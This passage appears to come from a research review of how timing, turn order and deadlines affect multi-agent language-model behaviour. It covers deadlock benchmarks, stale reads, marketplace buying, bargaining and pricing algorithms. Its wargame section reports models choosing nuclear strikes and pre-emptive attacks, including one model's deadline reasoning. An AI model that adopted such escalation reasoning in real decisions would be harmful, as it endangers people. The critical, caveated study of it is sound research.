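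*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) gave this task to groups of five copies of the same language model. At each turn, a philosopher could grab a fork, release its forks, or wait. A philosopher with both forks ate a meal and then put the forks down. In one version, all five acted at the same time. In the other, they acted in a fixed order, and each saw whether its neighbours had already taken the forks beside it.

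The table gives the results for games of up to 30 timesteps with no communication. "Random" is a program that picks its actions at random.

| Model | Deadlock, simultaneous | Deadlock, in turn | Meals per timestep, simultaneous | Meals per timestep, in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% | 0.446 | 0.115 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% | 0.455 | 0.078 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% | 0.437 | 0.112 |
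| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% | 0.146 | 0.057 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% | 0.271 | 0.093 |
| Random | 13% | 0% | 0.303 | 0.048 |

When they acted simultaneously, most of the models deadlocked far more often than the random program. This happens because identical models in identical positions tend to make the same choice, whereas random choices usually differ. Each result comes from only 20 or 30 games, so the smaller differences are uncertain. GPT-5.2's true deadlock rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 47%, so it may deadlock no more often than the random program.

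Taking turns eliminated deadlock for three of the five language models but not for Claude Opus 4.5 or Grok 4.1. These two often waited when they could have acted. Hasan and BusiReddyGari count a game that stalls until time runs out as a deadlock, even if the philosophers never form a circle in which each waits for a fork held by the next. Claude spent about 36% of its moves waiting in its deadlocked games, compared with 11% for Gemini in games without deadlock.

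Every model ate fewer meals per timestep when taking turns, but some of this loss may come from how the benchmark counts time. *DPBench* describes the turn-taking version in two ways. In one description, all five philosophers act in order within each timestep, and in the other, only one acts per timestep. If only one acts, each philosopher gets 6 turns instead of 30 over 30 timesteps. Multiplying the turn-taking figures by five corrects for this, and four of the five models then eat more per turn than when they act simultaneously. GPT-5.2's figure, for example, rises from 0.115 to 0.575.

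Turn-taking would still take more real time. Five models acting simultaneously can choose their moves in parallel, but a round takes five times as long if each model must receive the previous move before it starts reasoning.

The philosophers all had instructions to avoid deadlock, maximise the group's meals and share them fairly, so their deadlocks were failures to coordinate on a shared aim. Agents with partly opposed aims might do worse, because each would also have a reason to hold on to its fork and wait for a neighbour to give way.

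#### Talk, grab order and group size

Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested several ways to prevent deadlock in the simultaneous version. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the highest deadlock rate.

| Change | Deadlock | Meals per timestep |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.146 |
| One round of messages before acting | 87% | 0.141 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.557 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% | 0.532 |
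| Memory of the last three timesteps | 85% | 0.146 |
| Instruction to predict what neighbours will do | 5% | 0.585 |
| Instruction to wait sometimes before grabbing | 0% | 0.275 |
| Fixed grab order | 0% | 0.733 |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10% | 1.111 |

One round of messages did not help, probably because the philosophers sent their messages at the same time. All five could announce that they would take the left fork, and none could respond to the others' plans before acting. With three rounds, they could read each other's plans and change their own. Talking required four to five times as many model calls.

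In the three-round version, the philosophers did what they had announced about 76% of the time. That was enough when they all wanted to avoid deadlock. Agents with opposed aims might make misleading announcements, so this result does not show that talk without enforcement would prevent conflict between them.

Under the fixed grab order, even-numbered philosophers had to take the right fork first, and odd-numbered philosophers the left. Philosophers 0 and 1, for example, both reach first for the fork between them. The one that fails to get it holds nothing while it waits, which leaves its other fork free for a neighbour, so the circle cannot form. With five philosophers, this rule also produced more meals than any other change, though it shared them less evenly than three rounds of messages did.

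Larger groups deadlocked less often because a deadlock among ten philosophers requires all ten to hold exactly one fork each. The random program's deadlock rate also fell, from 13% to 0%, so the rate can drop without the models coordinating any better. Adding agents might make deadlock more frequent if they all needed a single resource.

These comparisons are good evidence that the protocol caused the change, because the model stayed the same. But Hasan and BusiReddyGari tried most of the remedies on only one model, with 20 games each, so other models may respond differently.

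#### Newer models taking turns

Newer models also deadlock when they take turns. Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) tested several in groups of five in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*. In each of five rounds, every agent acted once, in a random order. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 deadlocked in 10% of games, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30%, and GPT-5.4 in 53%.

Taking turns does not rule out deadlock. Suppose each philosopher in turn picks up the fork on its left. The last one finds its left fork free and its right fork taken. If it takes the left one, every philosopher holds one fork and none can eat. It could prevent this by leaving the fork, but it sees only the two forks beside it and has to infer what the others hold. Taking turns therefore helps only if each agent sees the information it needs and uses it well.

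These results are not a direct replication of the earlier ones, because the prompts and actions were different, the games were much shorter, and eating required a separate action. The study also had no version with simultaneous moves, so it cannot show whether taking turns helped these newer models.

A low deadlock rate can also be misleading. Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in only 17% of games, but its philosophers never ate. It still received a high score of 0.83 because the scoring formula mostly rewards avoiding deadlock. Hasan and BusiReddyGari also used this formula to train Qwen3-14B. In a single run, its deadlock rate rose from 87% to 90% and its philosophers ate fewer meals, though these differences may be due to chance. Tests of a protocol need to measure whether agents get anything done as well as whether they avoid a clash.

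### Acting on outdated information

An agent that sees another's move may still act on old information if it thinks for too long. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example with two coding agents in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. Agent A reads a file containing a function called `f_A` and spends several minutes writing code that uses it. Meanwhile, agent B renames the function to `func_A`. Each agent does its own job correctly, but A's code no longer works because it uses the old name, a problem computer scientists call a stale read.

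Stale reads are a particular problem for language models because a model may reason for minutes, while changing a file takes milliseconds. Suppose agent A relies on a file that another agent changes at random moments, once every 10 minutes on average. If A reasons for two minutes, there is an 18% chance that the file changes before A finishes. If ten other agents each change the file that often, the chance is 86%. With one other agent, if A needed only 50 milliseconds, the chance would be less than 0.01%.

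Delays can lead to two related errors that look like hostility to an agent that does not know about the delay. If two agents edit copies of the same file and save them separately, the later save erases the earlier agent's work, and the earlier agent could mistake this for sabotage. An agent may also act on a plan before it receives a correction that another agent has already sent, and the sender could mistake this for defiance.

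#### Late moves in real-time games

Acting late has a large effect in *ROAR*, the benchmark built on shooter games. Gemini 3.1 Pro typically took 3.2 seconds to respond, and the game advanced one step every 40 milliseconds, so about 80 steps passed before its action took effect. On a level where four agents had to collect coins together, Gemini's score fell from 0.78 in turn-based play to 0.04 in real time, and GPT-5.4's fell from 0.31 to 0.02.

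A breakdown of cooperation does not explain most of this collapse, because Gemini's score also fell from 0.93 to 0.16 when it played a similar level alone. A simple rule-based bot with almost no delay scored 0.34 on the cooperative level in real time, far more than either language model. Putting one model in control of all four characters improved coordination in turn-based play, but it increased Gemini's typical response time to 4.9 seconds and brought little or no benefit at 40 milliseconds. If the other agents do not wait, the delay caused by coordinating can outweigh the benefits.

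Late messages do not always matter much. In the game by Casey and colleagues, messages could arrive late or be cut short by a length limit. The researchers classified one agent's behaviour in each game twice, once from everything it wrote and once from what the others received. The two classifications differed in only 13 of 392 games.

#### Preventing stale reads

*CoAgent* (2026) describes three ways current systems keep agents from interfering with one another. They run one agent at a time, let each agent change only its own part of the shared data, or give each agent a separate copy and merge the copies at the end.

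Running agents one at a time prevents stale reads but can be very slow. Yang and colleagues cite MegaAgent, a system that took 800 seconds on a task when groups of agents worked in parallel and 4,505 seconds when they did not. A system can instead impose an order only where one task depends on another. Yang and colleagues report that CodeR, a system for fixing software bugs, solved 22% of its tasks with a plan that put dependent steps in order and 10% without that plan.

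Giving each agent its own copy of the code can also help. In CAID, another coding system, teams succeeded 63.3% of the time when agents had separate copies and the system checked the merged result. Without separate copies, they succeeded 55.5% of the time, slightly less than the 57.2% for a single agent. These comparisons come from different systems and tasks, and Yang and colleagues selected them to support the case for better coordination controls. They show that such controls can matter, but they don't measure how much of the failure in a typical system comes from timing.

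In their slides for *Position*, the researchers argue that better models alone will not solve the problem, because the chance of interference approaches certainty as more agents share the same data. This is true if the agents keep changing things that others rely on, but dividing the work can prevent much of the interference. A capable model can also recognise harmless changes. For example, if another agent has only added a line to a log, an agent that read the log earlier may be able to continue without losing any work.

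When agents need to change the same file, the system has to decide whose change takes effect. It can let the first agent lock the file, but then the others must wait while that agent reasons, perhaps for minutes. If agents need several files, locks can also recreate the dining philosophers' deadlock. The system can instead let all the agents work at once and reject any change based on an outdated version. The agent that finishes first then keeps its work and the slower ones must start again, so agents with opposed aims have a reason to rush.

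## Simulated crises: deadlines and pre-emptive attack

As a deadline approaches, an attacker has less to fear from retaliation. Researchers have begun to study how language models react to this by having them play the leaders of rival states. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), an early wargame study, found that all five models tested showed some form of escalation, and that the models sometimes justified it by the advantage of striking first. Two later studies address timing more directly. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) compared crises with and without a deadline, and *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested how agents behave when they know how long a game will last.

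### A tournament of nuclear crises

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in all. Nine games were open-ended, with only a general limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12, 15 or 20 turns, depending on the scenario.

On each turn, the two models simultaneously chose a public signal of what they intended to do and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Neither saw the other's choices until the turn was over, so a threat could not affect what the other side did on the same turn. The models chose their actions from 30 verbal descriptions. The program internally scored these from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, with the first actual use of a nuclear weapon at 450.

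In general, the side that acted more aggressively gained territory in proportion to the difference in scores. A side that led by 5 points won at once. If neither side had won by the deadline, the side with more territory won. Actions at the nuclear level had a 5–15% chance of causing an accident, which escalated the action by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew that the escalation was unintended.

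The table leaves out games between copies of the same model when counting wins.

| Model | Wins, open-ended | Wins, deadline | Mean action score, open-ended | Mean action score, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 183 | 180 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline. The median of its highest action score in each game rose from 175, which means moving nuclear weapons forward, to 900, which lies between threatening to destroy cities and giving a final warning. Claude's median stayed at about 850. Its win rate fell largely because GPT-5.2 behaved differently. Claude won all three open-ended games against GPT-5.2 and lost all three with a deadline.

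### Why the final turn matters

Suppose a side is losing, and count a win as 1 and a loss as 0. If it holds back, it has a probability $w$ of recovering later. If it escalates, it wins with probability $s$, but with probability $r$ the other side retaliates on a later turn, at a cost of $C$. Escalating is better if

$$s-rC>w.$$

With $s = 0.5$, $r = 0.5$, $C = 1$ and $w = 0.3$, the left side of the inequality is 0, so the losing side does better by holding back. On the final turn, it has no time to recover and the other side has no time to retaliate, so $w$ and $r$ are both zero. Any chance of winning then makes escalation worthwhile.

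GPT-5.2 reasoned similarly in a contest over mining rights, all of which would go to the side with more territory after turn 15. It was behind on that turn and wrote that there was "no future turn to recover". It chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

The leading side may not expect a restrained opponent to escalate near the deadline. On turn 11 of a 12-turn standoff, Claude led GPT-5.2 by 3.98 points and predicted that GPT-5.2, which had earlier shown restraint, would stage a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy cities and won the game.

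Simulations probably exaggerate the effect because nothing happens after the final turn. When a real ultimatum expires, negotiations may end, but the other side can still retaliate. A real deadline can therefore reduce $w$ to zero while leaving $r$ high.

The final turn also can't directly explain every escalation. Half of the deadline games ended more than two turns early. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war on turn 4 of a 15-turn game. The prompt for that scenario gave players a reason to fear surprise attack by stating that the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated faced annihilation.

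Threats rarely seemed to restrain opponents. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of the models' 285 explicit conditional threats. The models were not committed to carrying out these threats. Payne does not report how often opponents de-escalated when they had not been threatened, so it is unclear whether the threats helped.

### How much the deadline explains

Payne acknowledges that the tournament cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the scenario, because no scenario was played both with and without a deadline. The open-ended games were about alliances and rising powers. Two of the four deadline scenarios threatened the state's survival, and the prompt for one of those two included the words "all options must be considered".

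Wording like this can matter even without a deadline. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on single questions about nuclear policy. Three of the models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use more often when the question included extra sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised a nuclear strike as a possible response.

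The contest over mining rights is a better test, because its prompt concerned minerals rather than survival. GPT-5.2's scores peaked at 450 and 725 in its two games of that contest, and never went above 450 in an open-ended game. This suggests that the deadline had some effect, but the prompt also gave the models the precise goal of holding more territory when time ran out.

A goal alone may be enough to cause escalation. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame in which AI players repeatedly avoided war over a border dispute, even after one side received more nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when that side also had the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they caution that their game also differed from Payne's because players wrote their own moves instead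 of choosing from a menu.

The scoring rule gave the models another reason to escalate, since a side that made concessions would usually lose territory. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding, even when it was losing. *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (2026) lists escalation caused by the way a wargame is judged among the main ways such simulations can fail. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) offers a different explanation: models learn from writings on nuclear strategy that discuss threats and resolve far more than backing down.

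The number of games was also small. If deadlines made no difference, GPT-5.2's win rate would still change by chance at least as much as it did, from 0 of 4 to 6 of 8, in one direction or the other about 6% of the time. The same is true of Claude's fall from 6 of 6 to 2 of 6. The two results are not independent, because both include the six games the models played against each other. The evidence that GPT-5.2 escalated further in deadline games is stronger, because its lowest peak in those games equalled its highest peak in an open-ended one.

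Accidents made GPT-5.2 look more extreme than its choices were. In the two games where it reached all-out nuclear war, it had chosen actions scored at 725 and 950, which the accident rule raised to 1,000. Scoring those two games by the actions it chose lowers its median peak with a deadline from 900 to about 790, still far above 175. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises the rule because accidents could only make an action more aggressive. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended.

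The tournament provides no evidence about turn order, because all moves were simultaneous. Payne reports a "first-mover" advantage, but uses "first mover" to mean the state whose role was to press for advantage, which won 10 of 18 games between different models.

### When one attack ends the game

Chupilkin used a much simpler game that separates knowledge of the deadline from the story around it. In each period, two agents choose whether to attack or do nothing, without seeing each other's choice. Any attack ends the game. The prompt ranks attacking alone as the best outcome, followed by mutual restraint, then mutual attack, then being attacked while doing nothing.

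This is the ranking in the Prisoner's Dilemma, except that an agent that attacks never faces retaliation in a later period. Here an attack gives that protection at any time, whereas in the nuclear tournament agents had it only at the end of the game.

Four models each played 20 games under each of four conditions. Every game stopped after 10 periods if nobody attacked, but in the baseline the agents did not know how many periods there would be. The other three conditions each changed the baseline in one way, by adding a third agent, telling the agents that there were exactly 10 periods, or letting them post public messages. The table shows the share of games that ended in an attack.

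| Condition | GPT-5 | Gemini | GPT-5 Mini | Claude Sonnet | All models | Attacks in period 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 95% | 90% | 75% | 0% | 65% | 51 of 52 |
| Three agents | 100% | 100% | 95% | 30% | 81% | 59 of 65 |
| Known length | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60 of 80 |
| Public messages | 90% | 50% | 30% | 0% | 42.5% | 33 of 34 |

**Known length.** Telling the agents when the game would end led to an attack in every game, even with Claude Sonnet, which had never attacked in the baseline. The games were equally long in both conditions, so this is much clearer evidence of a deadline effect than the tournament provides. Three-quarters of the attacks came in the first period. The models often reasoned backwards from the last period, as standard game theory predicts. Friedman and Oprea's students also knew when their game would end, but they mostly cooperated in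 continuous play. They could respond quickly to a defection, whereas an agent attacked in this game could not respond at all.

**More agents.** Adding an agent raises the chance of an attack even if no agent becomes more aggressive. If each of $n$ agents attacks independently with probability $a$, the chance of at least one attack is $1-(1-a)^n$. GPT-5 Mini's baseline rate of 75% with two agents implies that $a = 0.5$, which gives 87.5% with three. The same calculation for all four models gives an average of 71% with three agents. Chupilkin observed a rise from 65% to 81%, so about a third of the increase could come from the number of agents alone. Much of the rest came from Claude Sonnet, whose rate rose from 0% to 30%.

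**Messages.** When agents could send public messages, the number of games in which both attacked fell from 27 to 7, but the number in which only one attacked barely changed, from 25 to 27. Agents could not read a message until the period after it was sent, and most of the reduction in attacks came in the first period, before either agent had received one. Knowing that they would be able to communicate may have been enough to make the agents hold back at the start.

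#### How often the models cited pre-emption

Chupilkin also classified the reasoning the models wrote before each choice. Precaution or pre-emption, such as attacking to avoid the worst outcome, was the main theme of 27.9% of entries in the baseline and 34.4% with three agents. Reasoning backwards from the final period rose from 1.2% in the baseline to 27.3% when the agents knew the length of the game.

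These figures don't measure what share of attacks were pre-emptive, because about 84% of the baseline entries came from games in which nobody attacked. A peaceful game produced 20 entries, while a game that ended in the first period produced only two. A model's written reasoning may also not reflect what caused its choice.

The payoffs make it hard to tell whether agents attacked out of fear or temptation. Attacking protects an agent from the worst outcome but also gives it a chance at the best one, and both reasons appear in a single GPT-5 entry. Rerunning the experiment with the payoffs of Schelling's surprise-attack game, which remove the temptation, would show how much of the aggression was pre-emptive.

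### An experiment on turn order and deadlines

No published crisis simulation appears to have compared simultaneous with alternating moves, or to have varied the deadline in a fixed scenario. Chupilkin's known-length condition comes closest, but it uses an abstract game with only two actions. Later work has varied other features. Jensen and colleagues asked models separate questions rather than having them take turns, and Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, studied the effect of the language in which models reason. *Impartial Combinatorial Games and the Nuclear Escalation Ladder* (2026) examines mathematically which side is forced to act, but it leaves out payoffs and is not meant to predict behaviour. League and Dawson propose an experiment with a single model and scenario that would vary the models' goals and the format of their moves rather than timing.

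A better test would use one scenario and one fixed version of a model in four conditions. Moves would be either simultaneous or alternating, and the researchers would either tell the agents that the game ends after turn 15 or not tell them when it ends. Every game would end after turn 15 and use the same scoring rule. With alternating moves, the researchers would choose at random which side went first, because the side that moves last can attack without facing a reply. They would turn off accidents and record the most escalatory action each side chose. If one condition led to nuclear use in 50% of games and another in 75%, about 58 games per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

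In a fifth condition, the game could have a small chance of ending after each turn from turn 10 onwards, so neither side could be sure that an attack would go unanswered. If this led to less escalation than a known deadline, an uncertain end would be a promising remedy for crises in which someone can control when the interaction stops.

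## Simulated buying and selling: first offers, reply speed and price updates

When agents trade, timing can matter even without a threat or deadline. A buying agent has to decide how long to wait for a better offer, and a pricing program may change its price at the same time as its rivals or at a different time. Companies already use both kinds of program, but most of the evidence on how timing affects them comes from simulated markets.

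### Buying from whoever replies first

In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), language models act for both customers and businesses in a simulated market. A customer's agent, called the assistant, receives a request, such as crispy flautas from a restaurant with live music and outdoor seating. It searches a directory, messages some of the businesses it finds, and receives replies and priced proposals. To buy, it pays for one. To the customer, a purchase that meets every requirement is worth twice the usual price of the items, and any other purchase is worth nothing. If a meal usually costs $10, the customer gains $11 by paying $9 for the right meal and loses $9 by paying for the wrong one.

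Bansal and colleagues examined separately how a business's place in the search results and the order in which proposals arrived affected the assistants' choices. Search position made little difference to the stronger models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which chose three identical businesses about equally often. Arrival order had a large effect on every model. Assistants bought from the first business to send a proposal in 60–100% of cases, and rarely from the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for replying first.

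That range leaves out the smallest advantage, which was 4.5-fold. When GPT-4.1 hired contractors, it took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. The larger ratios are also imprecise because they divide by a number close to zero. If the first proposal wins 90 of 100 purchases and the third wins 3, the ratio is 30, but three more purchases for the third would halve it.

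A preference for the first proposal hurts the customer only when a later proposal would have been better. The three businesses in the search-results test were identical, and if their proposals were too, an assistant had no reason to wait. Bansal and colleagues have some indirect evidence that a preference for the first proposal does hurt customers. When they raised the number of search results from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 running with minimal reasoning, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. They hypothesize that assistants with a longer list contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted an early proposal from one of them.

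In the simulated marketplace, the business that replies first gains because the assistant stops looking. This differs from leading in quantity competition, where a firm gains because its rival sees its output and produces less. Rival businesses in the marketplace cannot respond to a proposal because it goes only to the assistant.

### From competing on price to competing on speed

Suppose two restaurants each sell a meal for $10 that costs them $6 to make. A customer's assistant accepts the first proposal 90% of the time, and otherwise compares both and buys the cheaper one. If the restaurants reply equally fast, each makes half the sales and an average profit of $2 per customer.

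A restaurant that cuts its price to $9 wins every comparison, but its share of sales rises only from 50% to 55%, so its profit falls to $1.65 per customer. If it raises its price to $12 instead, it loses every comparison but earns $2.70 per customer, as long as the assistant accepts the price.

Now suppose a restaurant can pay $1 per customer for software that always replies before a slower rival. The table shows the profit per customer for a restaurant that charges $10.

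| | Rival stays slow | Rival speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay slow** | $2.00 | $0.20 |
| **Speed up** | $2.80 | $1.00 |

Each restaurant earns more if it speeds up, whatever the other does, so both buy the software and each earns $1 instead of $2. This is a wasteful contest, like the speed races between trading firms in finance, and it counts as a conflict under the definition used here. The customer gets a faster reply but still pays $10.

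If the assistant always compared the two proposals, cutting the price to $9 would instead raise a restaurant's profit to $3, and speeding up would lower it to $1. With these numbers, cutting the price raises profit if the assistant takes the first proposal less than two-thirds of the time. GPT-4.1 was below that threshold with contractors, taking the first proposal 60% of the time, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took it every time under some conditions.

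An assistant, or the platform it uses, could end this race by holding all proposals until a fixed time and then comparing them. A delay of a few seconds wouldn't matter to someone ordering dinner. But this works only if the assistant chooses on price and quality rather than taking the first proposal on the list.

### Whether newer models behave the same way

No one appears to have repeated the first-proposal test on 2026 models. A later Microsoft post mentions that agents accepted the first proposal up to 93% of the time, but it is describing the original study, which Microsoft researchers led. Other recent experiments test parts of the behaviour.

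Most models can compare options they see all at once. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between real New York hotels and presented each choice in both orders. Five small or weak models picked the first hotel listed 88–100% of the time. The other 23, including GPT-5.4, did so at most 80.7% of the time, and nearly all responded to price. Models that read the options still paid different prices from the same lists, with GPT-5.4 averaging $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini $393.

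A smaller preference for the top of the list can still be worth money to a seller. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured this value by raising the price of the first of two otherwise identical products until the model chose it only half the time. For models that are very sensitive to price, being first was worth at most 3.2% of the price. For GPT-4o mini it was worth 14%, and for two models that hardly react to price, more than 80%. These were mostly older models. Buecheler and colleagues warn that a simple average can hide the preference. If a model always picks the first product and each product comes first half the time, each gets 50% of the choices, which looks like indifference.

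Holding proposals and showing them together should therefore help with most current models, especially if the platform shuffles the list. It is less clear whether newer models would wait for proposals unless they had to. In *PrefBench* (2026), models act as sellers that do not know how much a buyer is willing to pay. DeepSeek V4 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6 Plus each ended at least 7,408 of 7,500 negotiations in the first round, even though they were told not to aim only for immediate acceptance and could see how many turns remained. They made a deal more than 99% of the time but earned far less than sellers following a simple rule for making concessions.

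*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes an AI seller that received opening bids of $9.00 to $10.50 from three buyers and immediately concentrated on the highest bidder. That buyer could have paid up to $25.40, but another, whom the seller never approached, could have paid $40.11. After reinforcement learning that rewarded better results, the seller used its first three turns to quote each buyer the list price of $34.99 and see how they would react. This comparison comes from individual transcripts, but it suggests that training can reduce a fixation on the first attractive offer.

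Agents that take more rounds to reach a deal often do better in two-agent bargaining as well. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), Doubao 2.0 Pro closed deals in an average of 2.14 rounds when it was the seller and made the opening offer, and scored 0.55 on the benchmark's measure of surplus, the gain from trade. GLM 5.1 took 5.03 rounds and Claude Opus 4.6 took 4.39, and both scored at least 0.75. The models also differ in other ways, so the extra rounds may not have caused the higher scores.

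### Who makes the opening offer

An opening price can influence a negotiation even if it isn't binding. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026), older Gemini models bargained over a camera. The researchers varied the seller's opening price and, in one version, let the buyer name a price first. The table shows the average agreed price in dollars.

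| Buyer | Seller opens at 550 | Seller opens at 520 | Buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 444.6 | 432.1 | 422.6 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 470.2 | 455.4 | 434.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 481.4 | 476.0 | 485.6 |

For every dollar the seller took off its opening price, the final price fell by 18 to 49 cents. Psychologists call this influence of an initial number "anchoring". It may be reasonable here, since a buyer could take a high opening price as a sign that the seller has high costs. Making the first offer did not help every buyer, since two of the three models paid least when they opened the bargaining but Gemini 1.5 Flash paid most when it did.

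Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, found a stronger effect in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both post prices and trade as soon as a bid meets an asking price. Each of the 11 buyers had a private maximum price, and each of the 11 sellers had a private minimum. The program repeatedly chose an agent at random to act, so chance decided whether a buyer or a seller made the opening offer.

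When all the traders ran on GPT-5.4, the side that opened usually tried to make a profit. Traders on the other side almost always made their first offer at their own limit, which left them no profit, although they could have started with a more ambitious offer and improved it later. With GPT-5.4 mini, the pattern partly reversed. In some runs, the side that opened gave up its whole profit and the other side asked for more.

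In the same experiment, traders running on GPT-5.4 were slow to close deals. They mostly improved their offers by one cent at a time and waited until the gap between the best bid and the best asking price had almost closed. Each round lasted at most 300 turns, and closing a $1 gap in one-cent steps takes about 100. In an efficient market, six pairs would have traded per round, but the average was never higher than 3.8. The traders realised only 36–67% of the possible gains, compared with 79–91% for GPT-5.4 mini. Excessive patience thus caused a conflict in which many buyers and sellers who could have agreed on a price did not trade. Struski and colleagues acknowledge that a longer round might have allowed more trades.

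### When the opening order makes no difference

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied a negotiation in which theory predicts that the length of the talks depends on who makes the first offer. A seller and a buyer take turns proposing a quantity of goods and a total payment, for at most ten rounds. The buyer knows whether demand for the goods is high or low, but the seller knows only that each is equally likely.

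If the buyer makes the first offer, it can propose a contract that shows its level of demand, and the seller should accept in the first round. If the seller makes the first offer, it should propose a contract that only a high-demand buyer would accept. A low-demand buyer rejects this and makes a counteroffer, which the seller accepts in the second round. The predicted average is therefore 1 round when the buyer goes first and 1.5 when the seller does.

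Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each bargained with copies of themselves in 2,160 such negotiations. The negotiations took an average of 2.97 rounds when the buyer opened and 2.99 when the seller did. Buyers also got a similar share of the gains in both cases, 54.1% when they opened and 52.8% when the seller did. Only efficiency clearly differed, with the agents realising 94.8% of the possible gains when the buyer opened and 96.1% when the seller did.

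The prediction failed partly because the sellers did not use the opening offer to find out the buyer's demand. They proposed 60.5 units on average, close to the midpoint between high and low demand, which suited neither kind of buyer. When buyers opened, they proposed quantities that matched their demand, but the agents still haggled for about three rounds.

The supply-chain result seems to conflict with the anchoring in the camera experiment. The supply-chain agents were newer models, and both sides knew the seller's production cost and the retail price. An opening offer may have less influence when both agents can already calculate a reasonable deal. Neither experiment varied this information, so this explanation is untested.

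#### Patience as an instruction

The agents' patience affected how they split the gains far more than who made the first offer did. Liang and Xu told both agents how much each would lose by waiting. With a patience of 0.9, a deal made one round later is worth 90% as much. Buyers got 70.9% of the gains when their patience was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, and 40.2% when these values were reversed. Patience accounted for 90% of the explained variation in the split, and who made the first offer accounted for almost none.

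A firm can set its agent's patience in the instructions, regardless of how much a delay would actually hurt the firm. A round between language models takes seconds, so the firm loses little by telling its agent to be very patient. The instruction then works like a commitment to hold out, but the other side has to believe it. The experiment's prompts stated both agents' patience as a fact, whereas a real counterpart would have to rely on the firm's claim. If both firms choose maximum patience, neither gains an advantage and the talks may last longer. In the experiment, talks took 3.39 rounds when both agents had a patience of 0.9, more than with any other combination.

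#### Negotiators already in use

According to Liang and Xu, Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and other large buyers, including Boeing and BP, use similar services. In Project Deal, a demonstration by Anthropic, employees' Claude agents traded real personal belongings without a human approving each step, and the more capable agents got better prices.

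Liang and Xu give no reply times for these systems and describe no bad deals caused by timing, so we cannot tell from their list of users whether the preference for early offers causes losses in practice. They do note that companies subject such negotiators to approval rules, cost checks and human sign-off. The simulations had none of these safeguards, which would also slow down an agent about to accept the first offer it received.

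### Pricing programs that update together or apart

Many sellers now leave pricing to software, which may change a price when stock runs low or website traffic rises. Rival programs therefore rarely change prices at the same moment, and some sellers exploit the difference in timing. Conjeaud and colleagues found a repricing company that advises customers to "schedule your most aggressive moves during their off-hours", when competitors are unlikely to respond.

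Their simulation measures how much this matters. Each of two firms has a clock that rings at random moments. When a firm's clock rings, it chooses a new price, and its rival also chooses one with probability $q$. If $q = 0$, the firms never update together, and if $q = 1$, they always do. If $q = 0.25$, both firms update in a quarter of the moments when at least one does.

Conjeaud and colleagues measure collusion by comparing the firms' average profit $\pi$ with the profit $\pi_N$ they would earn at competitive prices and the profit $\pi_M$ they would earn at the monopoly price:

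$$\text{collusion index} = \frac{\pi-\pi_N}{\pi_M-\pi_N}.$$

The index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. Nobody instructs the programs to collude, so the index can rise only if they learn to keep prices high.

#### Learners without memory

The simplest programs in the simulation have no information about their rival. Each keeps an estimate of how profitable every possible price is. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate and occasionally tries one at random. After each period, it revises only the estimate for the price it has just charged. High prices can return because the other estimates don't change.

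For example, suppose each firm can charge a high or a low price. Both earn 3 if both prices are high and 1 if both are low. If only one is low, that firm earns 4 and the other earns 0. Suppose both firms are in a price war, and each estimates that the low price is worth 3 and the high price 2. Each firm updates its estimate for the price it just charged, adding 90% of the old estimate to 10% of the latest profit. (The real programs also give weight to future profits.) The low price now earns only 1, so after seven updates its estimate falls to 1.96, below the estimate of 2 for the high price.

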